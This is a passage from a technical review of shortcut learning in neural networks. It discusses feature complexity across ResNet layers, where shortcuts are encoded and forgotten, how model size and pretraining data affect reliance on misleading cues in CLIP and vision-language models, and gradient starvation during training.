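where I₁ is the usable information at the first layer, and so on. The table works this out for four invented features in a network with five layers:

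| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable throughout | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Readable only at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Readable from the middle | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Partly readable until the end | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

The last two features have the same score, although one is largely readable at layer 3 and the other only at layer 5. K is an average of readability, so it doesn't count the layers a feature needs.

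Fel and colleagues state that K would measure computation if each layer made every feature as easy for the probe to read as a network of that depth could. If a layer holds a feature in a form that only later layers can decode, K overstates the feature's complexity.

### Grass, ears and whiskers

To see what the scores mean, Fel and colleagues grouped the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 that spanned the range of complexity. The simplest features respond to colours (grass, sky, sea), lines, blurred backgrounds and the text of watermarks. The most complex include ones that respond to ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers. Features of intermediate complexity respond to signs of poor image quality and of people, although ImageNet has no general category for people. Earlier sections described networks that used grass and watermark text as shortcuts, but Fel and colleagues did not test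 which of their features are shortcuts.

Simple and complex features also reach the output in different ways. A ResNet consists of blocks, and each block adds its own result to its input:

output = input + g(input),

where g stands for the layers inside the block. The path that carries the input past these layers unchanged is a residual connection. Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex ones. From about the third block on, the residual connections already carried nearly all the information about the simple features. The complex features built up gradually, with contributions from both terms. A second ResNet-50 and a different measure of similarity gave the same overall pattern.

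Simple features also tend to appear earlier in training. Fel and colleagues tested how well a probe could read the fully trained network's features from its state after each of 90 passes through the data, and found a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a feature's complexity and how late it appeared. As usual, this makes it hard to separate ease of learning from ease of computation. But complexity accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in when features appear, so the network should contain many features that it learned at about the same time but that become readable at different depths. Comparing how much the network relies on each of these features would help to separate the two explanations, provided that the features also predict the labels equally well.

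The final layer computes a weighted sum, so a feature's contribution to a category's score is its value times its weight. Fel and colleagues define a feature's importance as the average size of this contribution. After the first pass through the training data, importance had no clear relation to complexity, but by the end of training the simpler features were generally more important. The complex features still mattered as a group, since accuracy fell noticeably when the researchers gradually removed the most complex ones.

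Some of this relation may arise because some features are more common than others. A feature present in many images has a higher average contribution even if its weight is no larger, and grass and sky appear in photographs from many categories. The search for directions may also favour simple features. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using the earlier network that output both an easy and a hard feature perfectly. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that network's last hidden layer, and the hard one for about 5%. A method that searches for directions that reproduce the activations will tend to find features like the easy one, so the 10,000 features may leave out some complex ones that the ImageNet network uses.

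### Important features become readable earlier

Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of 10,000 features after each pass through the training data. The average complexity of the features rose quickly and then levelled off, but among the most important 1% it fell as training went on. They compare this to sedimentation, with the most important features settling into layers near the input.

They suggest that the network is shortening the "programs" that compute its important features, much like Levin's universal search. This procedure runs possible programs side by side, starting with the shortest, and stops when one gives the right output. It favours programs that minimise

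length in bits + log₂(running time).

If training worked like this, it would favour less computation only weakly. Halving the number of steps from 50 to 25 lowers the total by one bit, the same as making the program one bit shorter.

The result has several other possible explanations. One is that the most important 1% of features changes between passes. After the first pass, important features had all levels of complexity. If the network then gave more weight to the simple features it already had, the average complexity of the top 1% would fall even if no feature moved to an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues extracted the features again after each pass, so their averages can't distinguish the two explanations. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language models, warns that matching features between separately extracted sets is error-prone, and fits a single set to all stages of training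 instead. Doing the same for a ResNet-50 would show whether individual features become readable in earlier layers.

Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe assumption clearly fails early in training, when some features are harder to read from the layers than they could be. This makes early scores too high. If the features later become easier to read, the scores of important ones can fall even if they need as many steps as before.

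Gradient descent could also move features to earlier layers without any penalty on computation. It strengthens features that lower the loss in every layer where they are partly present. Residual connections give early layers a direct path to the output, so a useful feature that is weakly decodable in an early block can grow stronger there.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured these paths in a ResNet with 54 blocks and 110 layers. The gradient can pass through each block or skip it, which gives 2⁵⁴ possible paths. Most paths go through about half of the blocks, but the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on its path. If each block multiplies it by a factor r, the average number of blocks on a path, weighted by the size of the gradient, is

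54 · r / (1 + r).

With r = 1/4 (an invented value), this is about 11 blocks, or 22 layers. Veit and colleagues found that most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

This mechanism in effect favours short computations, but it depends on the residual connections, since in a plain network every path from input to output goes through all the layers.

The order in which a network learns its features may also matter. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) tracked features through the training of two small language models and found about 50 in each that stayed stable. More than half of these existed after the first 1% of training. In the larger model, removing all the stable features raised the loss by 0.52, while removing features of the same kind with less stable histories raised it by 0.14. Most of the effect came from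 early layers. Features can therefore be important and sit in early layers simply because the network learned them first and built on them.

*On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2022) offers better evidence for a preference for few layers. It defines a network's effective depth as the first layer at which nearly every training example lies closest to the average of its own category. Beyond a certain number of layers, adding more left the effective depth roughly unchanged. If training did not favor few layers, we might expect deeper networks to spread the computation over more of them. The networks had no residual connections, so the short paths described above cannot explain the result.

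However, effective depth also rose when Galanti and colleagues replaced more of the labels with random ones. A single very wide layer can in principle memorise random labels, so effective depth may depend both on how many steps the labels require and on how hard they are to fit with layers of a given width. Early layers also do not always become more informative during training. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) reports that, as an image network trained, the accuracy of linear classifiers kept rising at its later layers but rose and then gradually fell at its early ones.

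Fel and colleagues studied one architecture with one training schedule, which they list as a limitation. Other results suggest the architecture matters. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects. Convolutional networks without residual connections represented colour most strongly, while ResNets represented shape most strongly, although both learned colour most easily. When images contained several objects, the ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape.

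### Swapping the training data block by block

Tsoy and Konstantinov also wrote *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, the study with shared blocks of layers from the previous section. It finds where in a network a shortcut does its damage. It covers three convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18 and the more modern ConvNeXt) and a vision transformer (DeiT), each divided into six blocks, with the final layer as the sixth. The shortcuts are a digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs, the background in Waterbirds, and a person's gender in photographs of faces, where the task is to recognise blond hair.

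Let E be a network's error on clean test images, where the shortcut feature does not predict the label. The damage from a shortcut is the difference between E for a network trained on shortcut images and E for one trained on clean images. Tsoy and Konstantinov split this damage by training a hybrid, whose early blocks learn from clean images and whose late blocks learn from shortcut images:

E(shortcut) − E(clean) = [E(shortcut) − E(hybrid)] + [E(hybrid) − E(clean)].

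The first bracket compares two networks whose late blocks both learn from shortcut images and whose early blocks differ. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore take it to measure how much the early blocks encode the shortcut feature, and so lead later blocks to rely on it. The second bracket measures how much the late blocks underuse the core feature even when the early blocks have learned from clean images.

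A reverse hybrid, which combines early blocks trained on shortcut images with late blocks trained on clean ones, measures forgetting. Training the late blocks on clean images cannot repair the damage that remains, because the early blocks have lost information about the core feature.

They then moved the boundary between early and late blocks one block at a time. With the digit, for example, VGG-11's error rose from 7.2% to 52.4%. The error was still about 44% when the first three blocks learned from clean images, but it fell to about 11% when the fourth block did too, so most of the encoding happens in the fourth block.

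The table shows how much of the encoding happened in the first three blocks and how much of the forgetting happened in the final layer. All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the shortcut matched the label in at least 99% of the training images.

| Network | Encoding, first three blocks: digit | Background | Gender | Forgetting, final layer: digit | Background | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
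| VGG-11 | 19% | 33% | 13% | 76% | 67% | 67% |
| ResNet-18 | 39% | 37% | 7% | 76% | 67% | 80% |
| ConvNeXt | 30% | 25% | 5% | 81% | 80% | 88% |
| DeiT | 81% | 51% | 16% | 81% | 69% | 85% |

In all four networks, encoding came before forgetting, but much of the encoding happened well past the shallowest layers. In the convolutional networks, the first three blocks contributed at most 39% of it. For gender, the fifth block alone contributed about 60% of the encoding in every network. Only the transformer encoded the digit mainly in its early blocks.

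No single block accounts for a shortcut. When one block of ResNet-18 learned from images with the digit and the other five learned from clean images, at most 5% of the damage appeared. When that block was the final layer, only 0.3% appeared, although the final layer accounts for 76% of the forgetting in the table. Both figures can be true because the earlier blocks learned from clean images in the single-block test and could adapt to the final layer, whereas in the test reported in the table they had already learned from shortcut images.

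Training from scratch made the damage worse and changed which blocks did some of the encoding. With the digit, ResNet-18's error reached 48.4%, almost twice its error after pretraining, and the contribution of its first three blocks to encoding fell from 39% to 18%. The contribution of the transformer's first block rose from 1% to 24%. The convolutional networks encoded backgrounds earlier than they had after pretraining.

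These results suggest that later layers help compute a shortcut, rather than just passing on a rule completed in the early layers. Swapping the training data of later blocks made a large difference in the vision networks, and it should have made little if the early layers had already completed the rule. A shortcut can still have an effect from the start. In one of the sound classifiers in *SpurAudio* (2026), changing the background sounds already lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points at the first layer. In a deeper network, the drop in accuracy grew towards the output.

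Where forgetting occurs also depends on factors unrelated to how much computation a feature needs. In the pretrained networks, the optimiser and how often the shortcut matched the label together explained more than half of the variance in where forgetting occurred. Neither factor changes how many layers it takes to recognise a digit or a photograph. In the transformer, the final layer's contribution fell from 81% to 64% when the digit matched the label in about 94% of images instead of 99%. In networks trained from scratch, however, the dataset and the architecture mattered more.

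The final layer's large share of the forgetting helps explain why Kirichenko and colleagues could repair so much by retraining that layer alone. But between 12% and 33% of the forgetting happened in earlier layers. This may be why Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that networks remain susceptible to shortcuts after such retraining, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* It also fits the results of Boland and colleagues, who reduced shortcut use in medical images more by correcting intermediate layers than by correcting only the final layer.

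Block-by-block training can miss the role of early layers in computing simple features. The clean CIFAR-10 images also had a digit in the corner, but it was chosen at random, and the clean Waterbirds images had random backgrounds. Early layers that learn to detect edges and colours from either set of images will also pick up the shortcut feature, so swapping their training data changes little. The first block of VGG-11 showed almost no contribution to encoding the digit, perhaps because it detects the digit's strokes equally well whichever images it is trained on.

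## How model size and pretraining data change the use of shortcuts

Most of the networks described so far have far fewer parameters than current models, and few were trained on more than ImageNet. Current models also learn from larger and more varied datasets. Model size, data quantity and data variety usually increase together, so if a large model relies less on a shortcut, we can't immediately tell which of the three helped.

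The first section's predictions about adding training data assume that the new examples come from the same source, so the shortcut stays as predictive as before. More varied data usually contain more exceptions, such as cows on beaches, which make the shortcut less predictive. All three explanations then predict that networks will rely on it less.

Extra parameters can also make a network wider instead of deeper, which adds no successive steps. If networks take shortcuts to save steps, widening them should make little difference to how much they rely on shortcuts. Widening should also have no effect if networks prefer the more predictive feature, provided that they could already compute both features. If they prefer the feature that is easier to learn, shortcut use could rise, fall or stay the same, because extra width can make one feature quicker to learn than another.

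### A thousand times more images

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest early comparison. It covers 52 networks and 90 people, tested on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated and noisy photographs, and the cue-conflict images. The models are now out of date, but few later studies compare so many ResNets of different depths. The table shows some of them. Its last column measures how much a network's mistakes fall on the same images as people's, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

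| Network | Training images | Accuracy on altered images | Agreement with people's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 million | 52.1% | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152 | 1 million | 58.4% | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT-M) | 14 million | 65.4% | 0.24 |
| ResNet-101 (BiT-M) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.21 |

Increasing depth from 18 to 152 layers raised accuracy on altered images by 6.3 points. Keeping the depth at 50 layers but training on 940 million images raised it by 11.8 points. The networks with more data also used other training methods, so the second gain can't be attributed to data alone. Accuracy on altered images is also only a rough guide to shortcut use, since a network can fail on a noisy photograph for many reasons.

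Geirhos and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 52 networks and found that training on more than ImageNet was a highly significant predictor of accuracy. The regression classed datasets only as small or large and did not include depth or parameter count.

In their comparison of errors on cue-conflict images, the agreement between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 was 0.59, although ResNet-50 has about three times as many layers. Two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a restyled version of it, agreed much less (0.27). For edge drawings the two figures were 0.68 and 0.10, though for silhouettes they were nearly equal. If the number of layers largely determined which features a network uses, we would expect the two copies of ResNet-50 to agree more than ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The predictivity explanation fits better, because networks trained on the same photographs can learn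 the same shortcuts.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, stood out for making errors like people's. It consists of an image network and a text network trained together on 400 million images and their captions. Training adjusts them to give an image and its own caption similar outputs. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. To test whether better labels explained CLIP's results, Geirhos and colleagues used it to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. That network was no more robust than an ordinary one. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image network also did poorly, so neither the labels nor the training objective alone explains CLIP's results.

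### Shape scores in large vision models

Most image classifiers of the late 2010s scored between 20% and 30% for shape on the cue-conflict test, where people score 96%. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports 87% for a vision transformer called ViT-22B, a record at the time. ViT-22B learned from about 4 billion images and then from ImageNet. It was larger than its predecessors and trained on far more data than most of them, so we can't tell from the record which of the two raised the score.

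Smaller comparisons help to separate them. The following shape scores come from Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*:

| Network | Training data | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 23.1% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 28.6% |
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 400 million captioned images | 20.8% |
| CLIP with ResNet-101 | 400 million captioned images | 25.4% |
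| CLIP with a large vision transformer | 400 million captioned images | 59.8% |
| The same transformer, fine-tuned on ImageNet | The above, then ImageNet | 32.1% |

ResNet-50 had a slightly lower shape score after training on 400 million captioned images than after training on ImageNet. A vision transformer trained on the same captioned images scored almost three times as high. So a large dataset is not enough to raise the shape score, and the architecture matters a good deal.

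Fine-tuning the transformer on ImageNet cut its score nearly in half without changing its size or depth. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found a similar effect when researchers froze CLIP's image network and trained only a new final layer on ImageNet. CLIP lost much of its advantage on images that lacked the usual misleading features. The final layer received the same features as before, computed in the same number of steps, so the difference must come from how it weighted them. But ViT-22B kept a high shape score after fine-tuning on ImageNet, so this loss is not inevitable.

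Among the largest CLIP-style models, those with more parameters don't reliably use shape more. One with 5 billion parameters scored 62.5% for use of shape, while a related one with 8 billion scored 56.6%.

Increasing model size has also not removed biases in the labels. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* describes simple classifiers trained on the features of several vision transformers to predict whether people in photographs were labelled "attractive" or "smiling". The gap between how often the classifiers gave these labels to men and to women did not depend on the size of the transformer. The paper describes this as unsurprising, since an accurate classifier reproduces the pattern in its labels. Larger models did, however, have more equal accuracy for men and women.

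### What a prompt can change

A vision-language model passes the output of an image network to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Gavrikov and colleagues had such models choose the best description of each cue-conflict image from a list. The shape scores ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ImageNet classifiers' scores but far below people's.

The LLaVA-NeXT series attaches language models of different sizes to the same image network, so the effect of language model size can be compared. The shape score was 0.2 points below that of the image network alone with a language model of 7 billion parameters, 2.7 points below with 13 billion, and 3.9 points below with 34 billion. Only the last difference was statistically significant, but a larger language model did not increase the use of shape in this series.

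The wording of the question had a larger effect. Prompts found by automated search moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape score between 49% and 72%, with little change in how often it named one of the two cues. Asking for texture generally worked better than asking for shape. People respond similarly to instructions. In the original experiments, asking them to ignore the shape lowered their shape score only to about 70%.

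Under a neutral prompt, the models assign nearly all their confidence to a single answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most likely answers included both the shape and the texture category for only 17.7% of images. The model may still have detected both cues in the other images, because the success of the prompts shows that the image network often passes both to the language model. As in the networks whose final layer Kirichenko and colleagues retrained, ignoring one cue saves no computation.

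### Animals on unusual backgrounds

CLIP did so well on older robustness tests that researchers wondered whether it had stopped relying on backgrounds. Those tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built one for CLIP in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from a nature website, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and chose for each animal one background on which a particular CLIP model did well and one on which it did badly. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. The test, CounterAnimal, has 7,174 photographs with easy backgrounds and 5,926 with hard ones.

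Wang and colleagues then tested CLIP models of different sizes trained on different collections of captioned web images. LAION-400M and LAION-2B contain roughly 400 million and 2 billion pairs, and DataComp-1B is a more carefully filtered collection. In this selection of their results, the last column divides the error rate on hard backgrounds by the error rate on easy ones:

| Image network | Training data | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
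|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 points | 1.78 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 1.75 |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 points | 1.82 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 1.90 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points | 1.88 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 points | 1.88 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 1.85 |

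Training ViT-B/16 on five times as much data from the same kind of source hardly changed the drop in accuracy. We would expect this if the background predicts the animal about as well in the larger collection as in the smaller one. Better data filtering and larger networks both reduced the drop, and Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to misleading backgrounds.

Every model in the table made between 1.75 and 1.90 times as many errors on hard backgrounds as on easy ones. The larger models made fewer errors on both, in about the same proportion. They may simply be better at recognising animals, which would leave fewer photographs in which the background can change the answer. *From What to How* (2025) similarly found that larger CLIP models were better at telling a category's true images from unrelated images as well as from misleading ones.

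The background may also account for only a small part of the drop. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used heatmaps to check whether a CLIP model's wrong answers on CounterAnimal depended mainly on the animal or on its surroundings. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share attributed to the background was similar, at 6.23% and 7.26%. By these figures, the background explains about one percentage point of the 14.5-point difference. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The easy and hard photographs also differ in the animal's pose and size.

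Heatmaps could miss some of the background's influence. If a model has narrowed its answer to jaguar or cheetah, the grass may determine which one it picks, even though most of the evidence comes from the coat. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) avoids this problem by masking out the background before classification. For two of the strongest CLIP models, the gaps of about 10% and 6% stayed almost the same, so they can't come from the background alone.

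CLIP still loses accuracy when researchers change an image's background. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, with almost no loss in some categories and more than 50 points in others. Flaws in the edited images may account for some of the loss.

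ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than CLIP models on CounterAnimal, but this may be due to how Wang and colleagues built the test. They chose animals and backgrounds on which a CLIP model failed, which makes CLIP models look worse, just as earlier tests made ImageNet classifiers look worse by using images on which those classifiers failed.

### When a wider network relies more on the shortcut

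Larger models can also rely more on shortcuts. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of the network while keeping everything else, including the data, fixed. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, where few of the blond people are men. They trained ten-layer ResNets with widths from 1 to 96 on these photographs, and gave examples from small groups, such as blond men, more weight in the loss so that every group counted equally.

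The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on the group where it did worst. As width grew, average accuracy improved, but worst-group error rose above 60%. Another experiment, on Waterbirds, put a simple classifier on top of a frozen network and varied the number of random features it could use. Worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 features and at least 42.4% once there were enough features to fit every training example.

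One proposed explanation for why larger networks can rely more on shortcuts is memorisation. A small network cannot memorise the exceptions to the shortcut, and because those exceptions carry extra weight in training, it lowers its loss by learning the core feature. A large network can use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the rest.

Their artificial data allow a rough calculation. There are 3,000 training examples, and the shortcut indicates the right label for 90% of them, so a network that uses it has to memorise 300 exceptions. The core feature is noisy. Even the best classifier based on it alone is wrong for about 15.9% of examples, which means memorising

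0.159 × 3,000 ≈ 476

of them. The shortcut requires less memorisation. If it matched the label in only 80% of the examples, it would leave 600 exceptions, and the core feature would become the better choice.

In a simplified linear version, Sagawa and colleagues prove that memorising an example requires additional weight. Training here ends up at the solution with the smallest total squared weight that classifies every example correctly by a fixed margin. The two options then satisfy

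squared weight using the shortcut ≤ a + b · (number of exceptions),

squared weight using the core feature ≥ c · (number of all examples),

where a, b and c don't depend on the number of examples. When exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut solution is smaller and training favours it.

Once a linear classifier can fit every example, training leads to the same solution with or without extra weight on small groups. A large network therefore behaves as if the shortcut had its original predictivity of 0.9, while a small one behaves as if the groups were balanced. This also explains why, in the artificial data, larger networks did better in the worst group when the shortcut matched the label only half the time or was a noisy enough signal. Without the extra weight, small networks did badly in the worst group too.

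Discarding data to balance the groups worked better here than weighting the data. Cutting every group down to the size of the smallest left only 3.4% of the face photographs. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the photographs. Their average errors were nearly the same.

Both features in the artificial data can be computed as a weighted sum, so the shortcut saves no steps, and widening a network adds no layers. A preference for features that take less computation therefore cannot explain why widening does harm. How well the features predict the label, together with a tendency to memorise as little as possible, explains much of the harm. But not all networks show this tendency. Those trained by Shah and colleagues memorised about 2,000 exceptions that a slightly more complex rule would have covered.

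*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a misleading feature and its loss on new data from the same source as its training data. Some reliance can therefore improve results on standard tests.

### Pretraining and rare counterexamples in language

Pretrained language models such as BERT do better than earlier models on sentence pairs where the usual shortcuts fail. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) traced this advantage to a small number of counterexamples in the training data, from which the pretrained models generalised better. When counterexamples were scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

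This suggests that pretraining makes the core feature easier to learn without making a model use it by default. Similarly, Lovering and colleagues found that their models needed fewer counterexamples when the core feature was easier to extract. A pretrained network has the same number of layers whether counterexamples are scarce or plentiful, so having enough layers for the correct solution does not ensure that the network will use it.

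Tu and colleagues also trained models on related tasks at the same time, which improved accuracy on the difficult pairs without reducing it on ordinary ones. Most of the improvement again came from learning more from the few counterexamples. More varied training can therefore help even if it adds no counterexamples to the task itself.

Much larger language models can still pick up misleading patterns when developers train them further. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared three Llama models on an instruction-following task. With DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, accuracy changed as follows when the spurious correlation in the training data rose from 10% to 90%:

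| Parameters | Accuracy at 10% | Accuracy at 90% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 37.4% | 35.8% | 1.6 points |
| 8 billion | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| 70 billion | 42.4% | 38.2% | 4.2 points |

The largest model was the most accurate in both cases but lost the most accuracy. With KTO, another method of training on preferences, the smallest model did best at 90%, scoring 45.0% against 41.6% for the largest. The differences are small and come from a single task, so they don't establish that size makes the problem worse, but they give some reason to doubt that it solves it.

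### Current vision-language models

The most recent measurements show that model size changes some preferences greatly and others hardly at all. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined pictures of different objects so that each cue indicated a different answer. They compared models from the Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4 families with people who saw the same images.

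Size had its clearest effect when the researchers wrote the name of one object across a picture of another. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, chose the pictured object only 29.4% of the time and otherwise followed the text, while the 27-billion-parameter version chose the object 96.5% of the time. In InternVL3.5, the figure rose from 39.5% at 1 billion parameters to 95.2% at 38 billion. People chose the object 67.5% of the time, so the largest models were less affected by the text than people were.

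Most other preferences hardly changed with size. When one photograph partly covered another, people chose the one in front 59.5% of the time, and the models 51.5% to 56.5% of the time. The test closest to the old question of shape and texture combined the blurred outlines of one image with the fine detail of another. People followed the blurred outlines in 79.5% of cases, but no model did so in more than 61.0%. The preference for fine detail over coarse form has therefore weakened since the first ImageNet classifiers, but current models still follow fine detail more often than people do.

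Text in images has become more important as a shortcut since models began to learn from captions. *From What to How* identified more than 220 cases in which parts of a CLIP model responded to the wrong thing. Four causes recurred, including writing in the image and words with two meanings, such as "crane" for the bird and the machine. CLIP resisted misleading visual features better than ordinary classifiers did, but it handled writing and ambiguous words much worse. Written words probably predict captions well, which would be enough to explain why models learn to use them. The preference for text is hard to explain as a way of saving computation, because reading a word is not a simple visual task.

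Gavrikov and colleagues also tested how far prompts could change these preferences. In the four models they examined, a suitable prompt made the models follow the text in at least 98% of cases, or the object in at least 96%. Prompts were much less effective for coarse and fine detail. The team then used linear probes to look for each cue inside the models. The probes reached at least 96% for text and object, but at most 72% for coarse and fine detail.

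The information was more accessible than the probes suggested. The researchers added 32 learned vectors to the input of the frozen image network and trained only those vectors. InternVL3.5-8B then followed either the coarse or the fine detail in almost 99% of cases. The added vectors change what the network computes from the image, so this result doesn't show that the network had already separated the two cues. But the number of layers stayed the same, so the original model could have used either cue without extra steps.

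These models answered with a single letter. Written reasoning would have given them more successive steps of computation and might have changed their preferences, but the study did not test this.

### What happens when only depth changes

The ResNets come closest to isolating the effect of depth. Their shape score rose by 5.5 points between 50 and 152 layers with ImageNet training, and by 4.6 points between 50 and 101 layers with training on CLIP's captioned images. Both increases are much smaller than the 39-point gap between CLIP's ResNet-50 and its transformer, or the 28 points the transformer lost through fine-tuning.

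Even these small increases may not be due to the number of steps, because a deeper stack of small filters also covers a larger part of the image (see the section on texture). *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) found that a convolutional network with filters 31 pixels wide relied much more on shape than convolutional networks with small filters. A version with filters only 3 pixels wide had almost the same shape score as ResNet-152. So wider filters can increase the use of shape without adding layers.

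Comparisons between transformers isolate the effect of depth less well. The ViT-L/14 in the CounterAnimal test has twice as many layers as the ViT-B/16, but it also has wider layers and smaller image patches. The larger vision-language models exceed the smaller ones in almost every respect. In language, Mueller and Linzen separated depth from width, but they could not rule out that depth made grammar easier to learn during pretraining. In the small networks of Hermann and colleagues, adding layers increased the bias towards the shortcut.

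None of these studies isolates depth well enough to support the idea that networks prefer features that take less computation. A cleaner experiment might not help much either. If deeper networks used fewer shortcuts, the reason could again be a limit on what shallow ones can compute. If depth made no difference once a network could compute both features, that would fit a preference for fewer steps and the predictivity explanation equally well.

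## Causes in the training process that involve no computing cost

In several of the cases above, networks relied on a feature more than its predictivity warranted, even though it took at least as many steps to compute as the feature they neglected. Ordinary gradient descent can cause this in several ways that don't depend on how long the trained network takes to run.

### Gradient starvation

Once a network classifies an example correctly and confidently, that example has almost no further effect on training. One consequence is that features present in many examples slow the learning of rarer ones. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength.

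The effect is easy to calculate for logistic loss, the two-class form of the loss that most classifiers use. Let m be an example's margin, meaning its score, counted as positive if it is on the correct side of zero. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the example's effect on every weight is proportional to the error signal

1 / (1 + eᵐ).

The magnitude of the logistic loss's derivative with respect to the margin is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If a feature that is learned quickly brings all the examples to a margin of 5, the network then learns a slower feature at roughly 1.3% of the starting rate.

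Suppose that the label y is +1 or −1 and that a linear classifier receives two inputs, 4y and y. Both predict the label perfectly, and each requires one multiplication. The gradient for a weight is the error signal times its input, so each training step changes the first weight four times as much as the second. If both weights start at zero, the first is always four times the second. It also multiplies an input that is four times as large, so the first input has sixteen times as much influence on the score.

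When the margin reaches 5, the large feature contributes 4.71 of it and the small feature contributes 0.29. If the small feature had been the only input, the same amount of training would have given a margin of about 2.07. The large feature therefore reduces the small feature's contribution to about a seventh of what it would have been alone.

Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks are nearly unbiased towards amplified features. This is consistent with the example with inputs 4y and y, because the two classes in their data overlap. No linear classifier gets every example right, and very large weights would greatly increase the loss on the misclassified examples, so the loss has a single minimum at finite weights. Multiplying a feature by four divides its best weight by four and leaves its contribution unchanged, and gradient descent reaches this minimum if it runs long enough.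 In the example with inputs 4y and y, larger weights always lower the loss, so there is no minimum at finite weights. Many combinations of the two features fit the data, and the path that training takes determines which combination the classifier ends up with.

Pezeshki and colleagues showed a similar effect in a nonlinear network with 500 hidden units, which had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that the horizontal coordinate alone separated the classes by a narrow gap, and the network ignored the vertical coordinate. It still did so with longer training, a different optimiser or common forms of regularisation.

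A straight boundary takes less computation than a curved one, so this result alone also fits the explanation that networks prefer what is easier to compute. But Pezeshki and colleagues restored the curved boundary by adding a penalty on the square of the network's output, which they call spectral decoupling. The penalty stops the strong feature from pushing the scores ever higher, which leaves more error signal for the weak one, but it does not change how many steps it takes to compute either boundary.

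Their results on images need more caution. On handwritten digits with misleading colours, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%. But a quarter of the labels in this dataset are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label at most 75% of the time, while colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. Colour's higher predictivity is enough to explain why an ordinary network follows it here. The experimenters also used the test images to tune the penalty. In the blond-hair task, accuracy in the worst group rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, but the penalty had separate settings for each class, so part of the gain may come from correcting for the rarity of blond hair.

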